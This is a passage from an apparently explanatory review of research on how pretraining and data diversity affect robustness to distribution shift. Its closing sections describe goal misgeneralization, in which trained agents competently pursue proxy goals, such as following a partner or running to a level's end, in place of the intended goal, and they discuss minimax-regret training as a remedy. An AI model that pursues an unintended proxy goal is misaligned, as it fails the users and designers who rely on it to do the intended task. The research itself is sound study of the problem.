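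The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, both close reproductions of the original test sets. On CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. The theory predicts this, because a close reproduction contains few directions that the fine-tuning data lack. It also predicts that fine-tuning can win when the pretrained features are poor. With features from MoCo-v1, an older version of the contrastive method, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted half of Living-17 and linear probing 66%. With the better features, fine-tuning scored 77.8% and linear probing 82.2%.

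Early stopping didn't close the gap in practice either. Kumar and colleagues chose each method's stopping point and learning rate using its accuracy on the OOD test data, which nobody could do in a real application. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

The evidence on the features themselves is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign, but in the theory the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data don't move at all, whereas here the OOD features moved almost as much as the in-distribution ones. Real images from a new domain evidently share most of their directions with images from the old one. The results support the prediction about LP-FT much better, since LP-FT moved the features by only 0.0011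 for in-distribution images and 0.0009 for OOD images.

### What the account takes for granted

The feature-distortion account of how fine-tuning can lose robustness assumes that one set of features works for both the fine-tuning and the test distribution, and that pretraining has nearly found it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that pretraining can do this when its data cover the inputs of both distributions. They also point out that the diversity condition of Tripuraneni and colleagues is sufficient, though not necessary, for pretraining to get this close. The feature-distortion account therefore relies on the coverage and task-diversity accounts to explain where the robustness came from.

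It also assumes that linear probing on the fine-tuning data finds the right head. A spurious feature in that data can bias the head, and LP-FT then starts fine-tuning from the biased head. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that LP-FT didn't help on their in-support shifts.

Freezing the feature extractor doesn't guarantee that robustness survives, even when there is no obvious spurious feature. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compares CLIP classifying images by captions alone with CLIP using a linear head fitted on ImageNet. The new head raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 and fell on the other four. Both versions used the same features, so feature distortion can't be the cause. The new head probably relies on features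 that work best for ImageNet's own photos.

### Other ways to preserve robustness

Wortsman and colleagues propose a remedy that works for either kind of loss. They fine-tune the model and then average its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, averaging the two models' weights improved accuracy on the five shifted test sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. When only the head differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the models' outputs, which helps because the models tend to make different mistakes. Nobody has a full explanation of why weight averaging also works when all the layers differ.

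Much of the later work adds a penalty that keeps some part of the model close to its pretrained state, but researchers haven't settled which part to preserve. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that preserving the weights, features or output scores doesn't improve OOD accuracy for every network design. It instead penalizes changes in the model's predictions on simulated OOD images, which improved accuracy for a range of CLIP models. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) derives a bound with separate terms for the distance from the pretrained weights, the sharpness of the loss around the solution, and the stability of the features. On this view, keeping the features stable is not enough if the weights move too far.

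### Language models with a new head

Fine-tuning a language model to write text usually keeps the pretrained output layer, so training doesn't start from the random or zero head that the theorem relies on. This is closer to the second stage of LP-FT. The theorem applies more directly when someone adds a new head, for example to classify texts.

Tomihari and Sato (2024) studied this case in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They approximate a network by its first-order response to small weight changes. Within this approximation, one pass of fine-tuning changes the features of an input $x$ by

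$$\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the initial head and $\delta_i$ is the error on training example $i$. The matrix $\Theta(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly training on $x_i$ affects the features of $x$. For a linear extractor it is zero when the two inputs are orthogonal, which gives back the result of Kumar and colleagues.

The formula suggests two reasons why LP-FT changes features less. Linear probing leaves smaller errors $\delta_i$, as the original theory assumed, and it makes the head's weights much larger. If the weights double, a given error moves the features twice as far, but that change in the features moves the output scores four times as far, so the network can fit the data with smaller changes to its features. In experiments with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, linear probing increased the size of the head's weights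 26-fold on one dataset and 40-fold on another. LP-FT then changed the features less than fine-tuning did, and it was more accurate both in and out of distribution. Large heads also produce overconfident probabilities, but rescaling the scores afterwards corrects most of this.

The approximation may not hold for large models, which Tomihari and Sato name as their main limitation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that fine-tuning isn't always close to linear.

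Reward models, which score a chatbot's responses, offer a test with a more recent language model. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with a new head. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human preferences, some with the pretrained layers frozen and others with those layers trained too. They measured accuracy on two benchmarks whose prompts and responses were of different kinds from the training data.

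| Training comparisons | HHH-Alignment, frozen | HHH-Alignment, trained | MT-Bench, frozen | MT-Bench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8% | 65.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| 40,000 | 68.6% | 70.3% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| 400,000 | 66.4% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

Freezing the layers helped only with the smallest training set, and only on one of the two benchmarks. A larger set covers more directions, and features learned for predicting text may be poor ones for judging responses, so the reversal doesn't contradict the theory. Another way of preserving the features still helped with more data. Yang and colleagues also trained reward models that had to keep generating text from the same features, and with 400,000 comparisons these scored 79.8% and 73.4% on the two benchmarks.

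### Forgetting in language models

Most of the evidence on language models that keep their output layer concerns *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Forgetting is related to feature distortion but distinct from it, because it is measured on earlier tasks rather than on new kinds of input for the current task.

*RL's Razor* (2025) finds that a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task move from those of the original model, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs moves the answers less than training on given examples does, and it causes less forgetting. LP-FT has a similar advantage, since it also reaches a good solution near the starting point. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so KL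 divergence can't fully explain forgetting. More general training data doesn't reliably reduce forgetting. In *CapTrack* (2026), training on a broad set of instructions instead of legal texts reduced the loss of some abilities but increased the loss of others.

### Mixing later data into pretraining

The remedies so far change the fine-tuning, but Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained language models on web text, *post-trained* them on a smaller dataset to teach a particular ability, and then fine-tuned them on something unrelated, as a later user might. In one version, the post-training data were about music and the fine-tuning data were about chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they mixed into pretraining.

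When post-training ran until the models stopped improving, the amount of music in the pretraining data made almost no difference to their loss on music. But after the chemistry stage, the models pretrained on more music had clearly lower loss on music. Two models can therefore perform equally well on a task but differ in how well they retain that ability after further training.

Part of this benefit could come from seeing the music data more often. In a second experiment, each model saw every music example once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving examples into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split puts some of the examples in each stage.

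They explain the result with another two-layer linear network, in which each feature has its own pair of weights and contributes their product. Some features matter only for music, while others also matter for web text and chemistry. Pretraining on web text alone leaves both weights of a music feature near zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so post-training barely learns the feature and changes the shared features instead. The chemistry stage then overwrites those changes. If a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data is about music, a music feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta=50$ and $\alpha=2\%$ this is 1, which may be enough for pretraining to learn the feature. Chemistry data don't activate it, so the chemistry stage leaves it unchanged.

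In Kumar and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning also leaves features unchanged in directions that the data lack, but this does harm because the network uses the same head for familiar and unfamiliar directions. Fine-tuning therefore changes the head that is applied to the unchanged features. In Feng and colleagues' network, the music features have their own output weights, which fine-tuning on the chemistry data also leaves unchanged. Real networks presumably lie somewhere in between, and neither theory shows where.

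The benefit appeared in all four combinations of datasets that Feng and colleagues tried, and in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Both sizes are small by current standards. The experiments measured loss on held-out text, not accuracy under distribution shift, and didn't include reinforcement learning.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a related benefit from repeating a specialized dataset many times during pretraining and then fine-tuning on it. Models with a billion parameters reached lower loss on the specialized data and forgot less of the general text. They started closer to the fine-tuning target and so had to change less, like a network with a well-trained head. Loss on the specialized data fell by 2.0% for music notation and 1.5% for mathematical proofs, but by only 0.8% for chemistry, which the web text in pretraining already covered better.

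## Which account best predicts when diverse data will help?

Diverse data can have several of the effects described so far at the same time, so a result that fits one account is rarely evidence against the others. But the accounts require different measurements to test, and different results would count against them.

| Account | What to measure | Diverse data help if | They don't help if | Evidence against it |
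|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Weight ratio, on the features that the true and learned rules use | They add inputs that are common in the test | They add other kinds of input | High test error despite good coverage and a perfect fit to a large sample |
| Task diversity | How tightly low error on the pretraining tasks limits error on the new one | They add tasks that need neglected features | The added tasks need the same features as before | Diverse tasks and familiar inputs, but features that fail on a new task |
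| Shortcuts | Support for the shortcut relative to the general rule, such as the share of counterexamples | They break the correlation | They repeat it | Reliance on the shortcut that doesn't depend on this share |
| Rich features | Useful features that training would otherwise drop | They make those features useful in training | The head can't tell which features to trust | More features, with a suitable head, but no gain |
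| Connectivity | Links within and between classes and domains | They link the same class across domains | They link different classes just as strongly | No loss after removing the linking images |
| Starting point | Whether the fine-tuning source could produce the test inputs | Pretraining includes inputs that fine-tuning lacks | The fine-tuning data are biased | High effective robustness on in-support shifts |
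| Feature distortion | Quality of the pretrained features, and error of the initial head | Fine-tuning preserves the features they gave | Fine-tuning on narrow data changes the head and some features | Fine-tuning beats linear probing on large shifts despite good features |

The coverage and task-diversity accounts rest on theorems, which experiments can't refute. Experiments can only show that real networks don't meet the theorems' conditions, or that they do well where the theorems give no guarantee.

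### Quantity and variety on iWildCam

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed one property of the pretraining data at a time. They pretrained several kinds of image network and fine-tuned them on iWildCam, which has about 130,000 training photos of 182 animal species. For each version of the pretraining data, they fitted a line relating F1 scores on photos from familiar cameras to F1 scores on photos from new ones. A higher line means greater effective robustness.

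| Change to the pretraining data | Held fixed | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer images, down to 5,000 | 1,000 classes | Fell, and with 5,000 images was about the same as from scratch |
| A quarter of the classes, with four times as many images in each | 60,000 or 300,000 images in total | No change |
| 1,000 labels merged into as few as 5 | The images | Fell somewhat, but stayed well above training from scratch |
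| 4 subclasses in each class instead of 12 | 16 classes and the number of images | No change |
| Only objects instead of only animals | About 600,000 images | No change |
| Fractal patterns instead of photos | Number of images | Much lower, but above training from scratch |
| Pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion instead of photos | 150,000 images | No change |

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that quantity matters most, but its effect seems to level off. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million images lay on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Without fine-tuning, CLIP models trained on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION images also had similar effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and sketches. This agrees with Fang and colleagues, who ruled out dataset size as the cause of CLIP's robustness. Quantity probably matters most when the pretraining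 set is too small to teach a network good features.

The result with a quarter of the classes counts against the idea that more classes always bring more robustness, but not against much else. A few hundred randomly chosen classes still show many kinds of things in varied light and surroundings, so coverage may hardly have changed. The result is also compatible with the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues derived between classes and images per class. For a fixed number of images, the part of their error bound that depends on the number of classes is proportional to

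$$\sqrt c+\frac{1}{\sqrt c},$$

where $c$ is the number of classes divided by the best number. This has the same value at $c=\tfrac12$ and $c=2$, so a fourfold change can leave the bound where it was. Besides, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on new tasks. Better features could raise scores on familiar and new cameras together, which would move a network along the line without lifting it.

Merging labels is a cleaner test of task diversity because the images stay the same. Merging 1,000 labels into 232 reduced robustness, as the account predicts, but only slightly, and going down to 37 reduced it no further. Pretraining with even five labels still gave a clear gain over training from scratch, although the theory guarantees almost nothing with so few labels.

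The comparison between objects and animals is harder to explain with a simple version of the coverage account, in which the pretraining data must include the kinds of things that appear in the test. Only about 1% of the ImageNet images that Ramanujan and colleagues checked had both an animal and an object label, so animals in the object images are unlikely to explain the result. Coverage of edges, textures and lighting could still explain it, and would also fit the weaker results with fractals.

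All of these results come from one target dataset, iWildCam, and the results on DomainNet were different. On DomainNet, pretraining on ImageNet made no clear difference to effective robustness for most pairs of domains. The main exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches, where merging the labels into 232 classes removed the whole gain and 150,000 pretraining images gave no more robustness than 25,000. Even on iWildCam, the size of the benefit is uncertain, since Qu and Xie found that pretraining raised the score on new cameras by less than one point.

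### Changing the mix of domains at a fixed size

Kempf and colleagues tested variety more directly by training CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photos mixed with images from DomainNet. They kept the training sets at comparable sizes by removing some images whenever they added a style. Each test used 15 classes in one style, and the table shows the accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
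|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only photos | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photos and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photos and the tested style, without the 15 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| All styles, without the 15 classes in the tested style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All styles and classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

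Adding other styles to the mix helped a lot on clipart and sketches, slightly on infographics and not at all on paintings. Clipart and paintings helped most on sketches, while infographics and Quickdraw helped little or did slight harm. Sketches helped most on clipart. This roughly fits the idea that similar styles form links between domains, although Kempf and colleagues didn't measure connectivity.

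The gain also depends on what the training set already contains. Adding images in other styles to captioned ImageNet photos raised accuracy on sketches by about 12 points. The gain was only 3 to 4 points with two larger web collections, where the added images made up a smaller share of the data and some drawings were already present.

Adding sketches of the other 330 classes didn't help with sketches of the 15 tested ones. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of the 330 classes, a model can learn that sketches never show the other 15. They therefore replaced these sketches with sketches of things that weren't possible answers, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

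In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied combinations of properties instead of styles. They trained networks on some pairings of, say, shape and colour, then tested whether the networks could name both properties in the remaining pairings. With three shapes, three colours and one pairing for each, a fourfold increase in images still left accuracy 60% to 80% lower on new pairings. This is unsurprising, because shape and colour were perfectly correlated in the training data. The more informative result is that accuracy improved when they used more shapes and colours without enlarging the dataset.

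Their measurements also bear on the rich-feature account. Once training included about a quarter of the pairings, a head fitted to examples of all pairings could identify both properties almost perfectly. The networks' own heads got only 60% to 80% of the new pairings right, and passed 90% on most datasets only when training included more than three quarters of the pairings. By then the features were nearly additive, meaning the vector for a red square was close to the sum of one vector for "red" and one for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are exactly additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two pairings per property value are enough to classify all the others. So the arrangement of features matters as well as their presence. The images were mostly simple and synthetic, and Uselis and colleagues used the test data to pick each network's best training stage,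 so these accuracies are optimistic.

Other recent studies do less to separate variety from quantity. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026), training on more domains usually narrowed the gap between training error and error on a new domain, but each extra domain normally adds more images too. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, finds that diversity matters more than volume in robot learning, but notes that few studies vary the two independently.

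### Four additions to the cat-and-dog photos

Suppose the labelled training set has 10,000 daytime photos: 4,500 indoor cats, 500 outdoor cats, 500 indoor dogs and 4,500 outdoor dogs. The table shows whether each account predicts a benefit from adding each of four kinds of image. The model is tested on night photos, except when the added images are of indoor dogs, in which case it is tested on daytime photos with the settings reversed.

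| Account | Night photos | More daytime photos | Indoor dogs | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, if labelled | No | For indoor dogs only | No |
| Task diversity | Yes, in pretraining | Only through less sampling error | No, the task is the same | If sorting them needs neglected features |
| Shortcuts | Yes, unless most show one animal | No | Yes | If they weaken the link with the setting |
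| Rich features | Yes, if they make new features useful | No | Yes, shape becomes more useful | Probably, since shape is the main cue |
| Connectivity | Yes, even without labels | No | No clear prediction | If they link day and night |
| Starting point | Yes, in pretraining | No | Only in the fine-tuning data | Possibly, in pretraining |
| Feature distortion | Yes, in the fine-tuning data | No | No clear prediction | Only if they share directions with night photos |

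The accounts predict that night photos should help but differ on whether the photos need labels. The coverage theorem requires labels. In the connectivity theory, unlabelled night photos are enough if night-time cats are more strongly linked to daytime cats than to daytime dogs, perhaps through photos taken at dusk. Shen and colleagues' gains from unlabelled images support this. According to the shortcut account, however, if nearly all the new night photos show cats, darkness becomes a cue for "cat". The partial set of sketches in Kempf and colleagues' experiment caused much the same problem.

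Adding more daytime photos should do little for performance on night photos, unless the pretraining set is very small, where Ramanujan and colleagues found that quantity helps. For the reversed settings, adding photos that all follow the old pattern leaves the coverage guarantee unchanged, but the shortcut account predicts harm because the exceptions become a smaller share of the data. Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment with duplicated images favours the shortcut account.

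Adding 4,000 indoor dogs makes cats and dogs equally common indoors, but dogs still outnumber cats nine to one outdoors. If the network identifies shape correctly in 85% of photos, the best rule now follows shape indoors and always answers "dog" outdoors. Accuracy after the reversal rises from 10% to 47.5%, but accuracy on outdoor cats stays at 0%. The overall coverage guarantee doesn't improve, because the training set still has only 500 outdoor cats. If 4,000 outdoor cats were added as well, the best rule would follow shape everywhere and be right 85% of the time in every group.

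The stage of training at which the indoor dog photos are added should also matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' view implies that adding them to pretraining won't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data, whereas the rich-feature account allows that it could help somewhat by improving how well the model recognizes shape. One could test this by adding the same photos to one model's pretraining data and to another's fine-tuning data.

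The accounts disagree most about whether adding drawings will help. Drawings leave the coverage guarantee unchanged but could still teach a network to rely on shape. Experimental results on diverse data are also mixed. *MESA* (2026), a test of robot-control models, added demonstrations of 736 other tasks without increasing the computing budget and found no consistent gain. One model improved from 42.2% to 54.4% on tests of spatial generalization but got slightly worse on another set of tests, and a second model showed no significant change. By contrast, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that extra text of any kind, even documents with shuffled words, helped language models that were large enough and trained for long enough.

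The difference may depend on whether the extra data displace more relevant examples. Unrelated examples do this under a fixed budget, but they don't have to when the model is larger and trained for longer. Variety can also have another drawback. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), Azizian and Hasan proved that a choice of pretraining tasks that gives more robustness to distribution shift can increase the number of examples needed to learn a task.

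### Which predictions came before the results?

The shortcut account has the best record for someone choosing data before training. Kawata and colleagues' ratio depends only on the training data, and it correctly predicted that networks with more trigger tokens would need a wider range of gaps. Kempf and colleagues' test with the replaced sketches also came out as predicted. But in real data, one has to know or guess the shortcut before counting the examples that break it.

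The starting-point account also correctly predicted the results for most of the artificial shifts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues built. Their estimate of support is available before any fine-tuning, but it is more reliable for identifying where pretraining won't help than where it will. For example, a shift from one drawing style to another is largely out-of-support, yet Ramanujan and colleagues saw no clear gain from pretraining on ImageNet for most such pairs in DomainNet.

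The task diversity account has made one good quantitative prediction, the number of classes that Zhang and colleagues calculated from small pretraining runs, but that prediction concerned accuracy on new tasks. The connectivity account has a mixed record. Shen and colleagues fitted its formula for DomainNet after seeing the results, and its main ratio fails on iWildCam, but removing bridging images had the effect they predicted. Researchers can estimate connectivity before pretraining if they have class labels in both domains. The feature distortion account correctly predicted when linear probing would beat fine-tuning, but it requires a pretrained network, so researchers can't use it to choose pretraining data.

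The coverage account is reliable where its conditions hold, but it can't predict gains on styles missing from training. Nobody can check before training whether Aaronson and colleagues' condition for sparse rules holds. The rich-feature account mostly explains results afterwards, since there is no agreed way to tell from a dataset which features a network will keep.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on some domains, tested them on others, and compared two ways of predicting which test images a model would classify correctly. An image's similarity to the nearest image in a large web collection predicted this only weakly. *Alignment*, the similarity between CLIP's features for an image and its features for the correct label before fine-tuning, predicted it much better. Accuracy was close to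 zero for the worst-aligned images and nearly perfect for the best-aligned ones. This counts against the simplest coverage account, because having a similar image in the pretraining data wasn't enough. But alignment comes close to measuring whether CLIP can already classify the image, and it requires the correct label. Researchers can use it to assess what pretraining has achieved, but not to identify which data would improve the model further.

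## Does coverage of training environments prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal?

The accounts so far concern models that classify inputs or make predictions about them. In *reinforcement learning*, a network learns to act. This network, the *agent*, observes an *environment* such as a video game, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a *reward*, a number that depends on what happened. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Its *return* is the total reward from one attempt, or *episode*, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Training changes the policy to raise the average return. Many environments have *levels*, which follow the same rules but differ in layout.

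*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it often had a partner, controlled by a simple program, that visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the agent's view was flipped upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful. When the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it skilfully past every obstacle, even though it could observe the penalties it was getting, and it scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

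Following the wrong partner is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. An agent that gets stuck has instead lost competence. "Follow the partner" is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that earned reward in training. The reward was correct, since it always favoured the right order.

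### Many levels, one coincidence

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports agents that learned the wrong goal in four simple games, typically after training on 100,000 randomly generated levels.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, reward for reaching a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
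| Maze, reward for reaching cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, reward for reaching a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests, reward for opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

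The yellow gem is a wrong choice only if the designers wanted lines and not yellow things, and the training levels left that open.

CoinRun comes from a collection of games designed to make agents generalize, and its levels varied widely in their obstacles and enemies and in where these were placed. By training on such varied levels, the agent learned to run and jump through levels it had never seen. But in every training level, running to the end also meant reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues count varied levels as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and fails in a new level.

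Varying the coin's position did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and higher percentages helped more. A level with the coin away from the end is a *distinguishing situation*, in which an agent pursuing the proxy goal behaves differently from one pursuing the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar general lemma, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

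This matches the condition in the sparsity theorem that training must cover combinations of the features used by the true rule and the learned rule. Here those features are the positions of the coin and the end of the level. The coin was at the end in all 100,000 levels, so training never covered combinations in which the two positions differed.

Training doesn't have to cover every position of the coin, however. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level. Levels with the coin further left had a weight ratio of 0, so coverage of the test levels can't explain this. As in the copying task, the variety probably helped by making the wrong rule less useful. The maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using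 the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Perhaps an agent heading for the corner often comes across cheese near it, so a small region hardly distinguishes the two goals.

### Variety that nobody thought to include

A designer who already suspects a proxy goal can easily add training situations that distinguish it from the intended goal. Shah and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" would have earned the same approval in every training example. The absence of a pandemic was constant throughout training, as were countless other conditions, such as the absence of a major world war, and a designer would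 have to think of each one that matters.

In a small real example, they also showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues that evaluated expressions such as $x+y-3$ by first asking for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model also handled expressions with one or three, but when given $6+2$, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question, which no example had contradicted.

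Even datasets for image classification, a relatively simple task, often lack the relevant variety. But designers may not have to foresee the proxy goal if the training procedure can search for situations where the agent does badly.

### Why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study such a procedure in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They first show why ordinary training can fail even when it includes some distinguishing levels.

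Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal earns more than a constant $C$ below the best possible return. In all other levels, pursuing the proxy goal perfectly also earns the best possible return. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment.

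Training never finds the best policy, so suppose it stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls short by more than $\beta C$ in deployment. In training, this policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

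For example, suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes and elsewhere in 1%, and that reaching it earns a reward of 1. After deployment, the cheese is never in the corner. The table compares an agent that always goes to the corner with one that looks for the cheese but gets lost 2% of the time in every maze.

| Agent | Average return in training | Return after deployment | Largest shortfall in any maze |
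|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Looks for the cheese, sometimes gets lost | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The agent with the wrong goal has the higher average return in training. The arithmetic is the same under the coverage account. The mazes that distinguish the two goals have 0.01 times as much weight in training as at test time, so a shortfall of 0.01 in training can grow a hundredfold.

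The theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. The policy that training finds also depends on the network and the algorithm. In CoinRun, a 2% share of counterexamples was enough to make a large difference, and their share matters in a similar way in the XOR theorem.

### Minimax regret

The last column of the table suggests a different objective. The *regret* of a policy in a level is its shortfall from the best possible return there:

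$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

*Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ G(\pi;\theta).$$

One can think of this as a game against an adversary that picks the levels. If the agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese, the adversary keeps placing the cheese away from the corner until the agent goes for the cheese.

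Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels in deployment. A policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so in every mix of levels.

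It matters that the adversary maximizes regret, because an adversary that minimized return could choose a maze where the agent can't reach the cheese. Every policy scores 0 in that maze, so it gives no reason to prefer one goal over another. Regret there is also 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

The guarantee depends on several idealized assumptions. The agent must be able to observe everything relevant about the level; otherwise some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. The adversary must find the worst levels, though if it falls short, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the shortfall. The reward must also be correct in rare and unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have specified it badly.

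Finally, the agent must be able to train on the distinguishing levels. This requirement leaves part of Shah and colleagues' objection unanswered. Nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance, but somebody still has to build a simulator that can represent the situations in which that goal fails. If the simulator of the user's social life has no pandemics, the adversary can't choose one.

### How well does it work in practice?

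Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared three training methods:

- *Domain randomization*, the ordinary method, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution.
- *Robust prioritized level replay* also draws levels at random, but keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly.
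- *ACCEL* does the same and also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept.

With domain randomization, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest games unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. For cheese on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they didn't fail for lack of competence.

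The regret-based methods usually trained on distinguishing levels much more often than random sampling would have. In the corner game, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of randomly drawn levels were distinguishing, and some of the methods worked at lower percentages.

Their success depended on how well they estimated regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in a level. For that return, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both the exact value, computed with a graph algorithm written for each game, and the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. With exact values, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero, but exact values are rarely available outside simple games.

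When ACCEL estimated regret from the agent's experience, it did worse than domain randomization on keys and chests. In distinguishing levels of this game, chests are scarce and an agent is unlikely to score highly by chance. The highest return so far is then well below the highest achievable return, so the estimated regret is low and the adversary doesn't select the level.

The other failures occurred when distinguishing levels were so rare that the adversary seldom or never came across one. The edits in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a separate experiment that allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original distribution had no distinguishing levels.

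### Agents affect the states they encounter

An agent's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect which inputs it receives later. Even a training set that includes every level may therefore leave out important states within those levels.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on a game in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, with nothing else changed, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the game without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly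 like one trained on episodes of 200.

The agent's own skill caused this shift, since a clumsier agent would have left more monsters alive. In another game, an agent learned to chop trees that grow back more slowly when few are left. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and it got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues changed the game so that trees couldn't grow back after the last one was gone, the agent still cut them all down and could never recover.

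### Inferring a goal from behaviour

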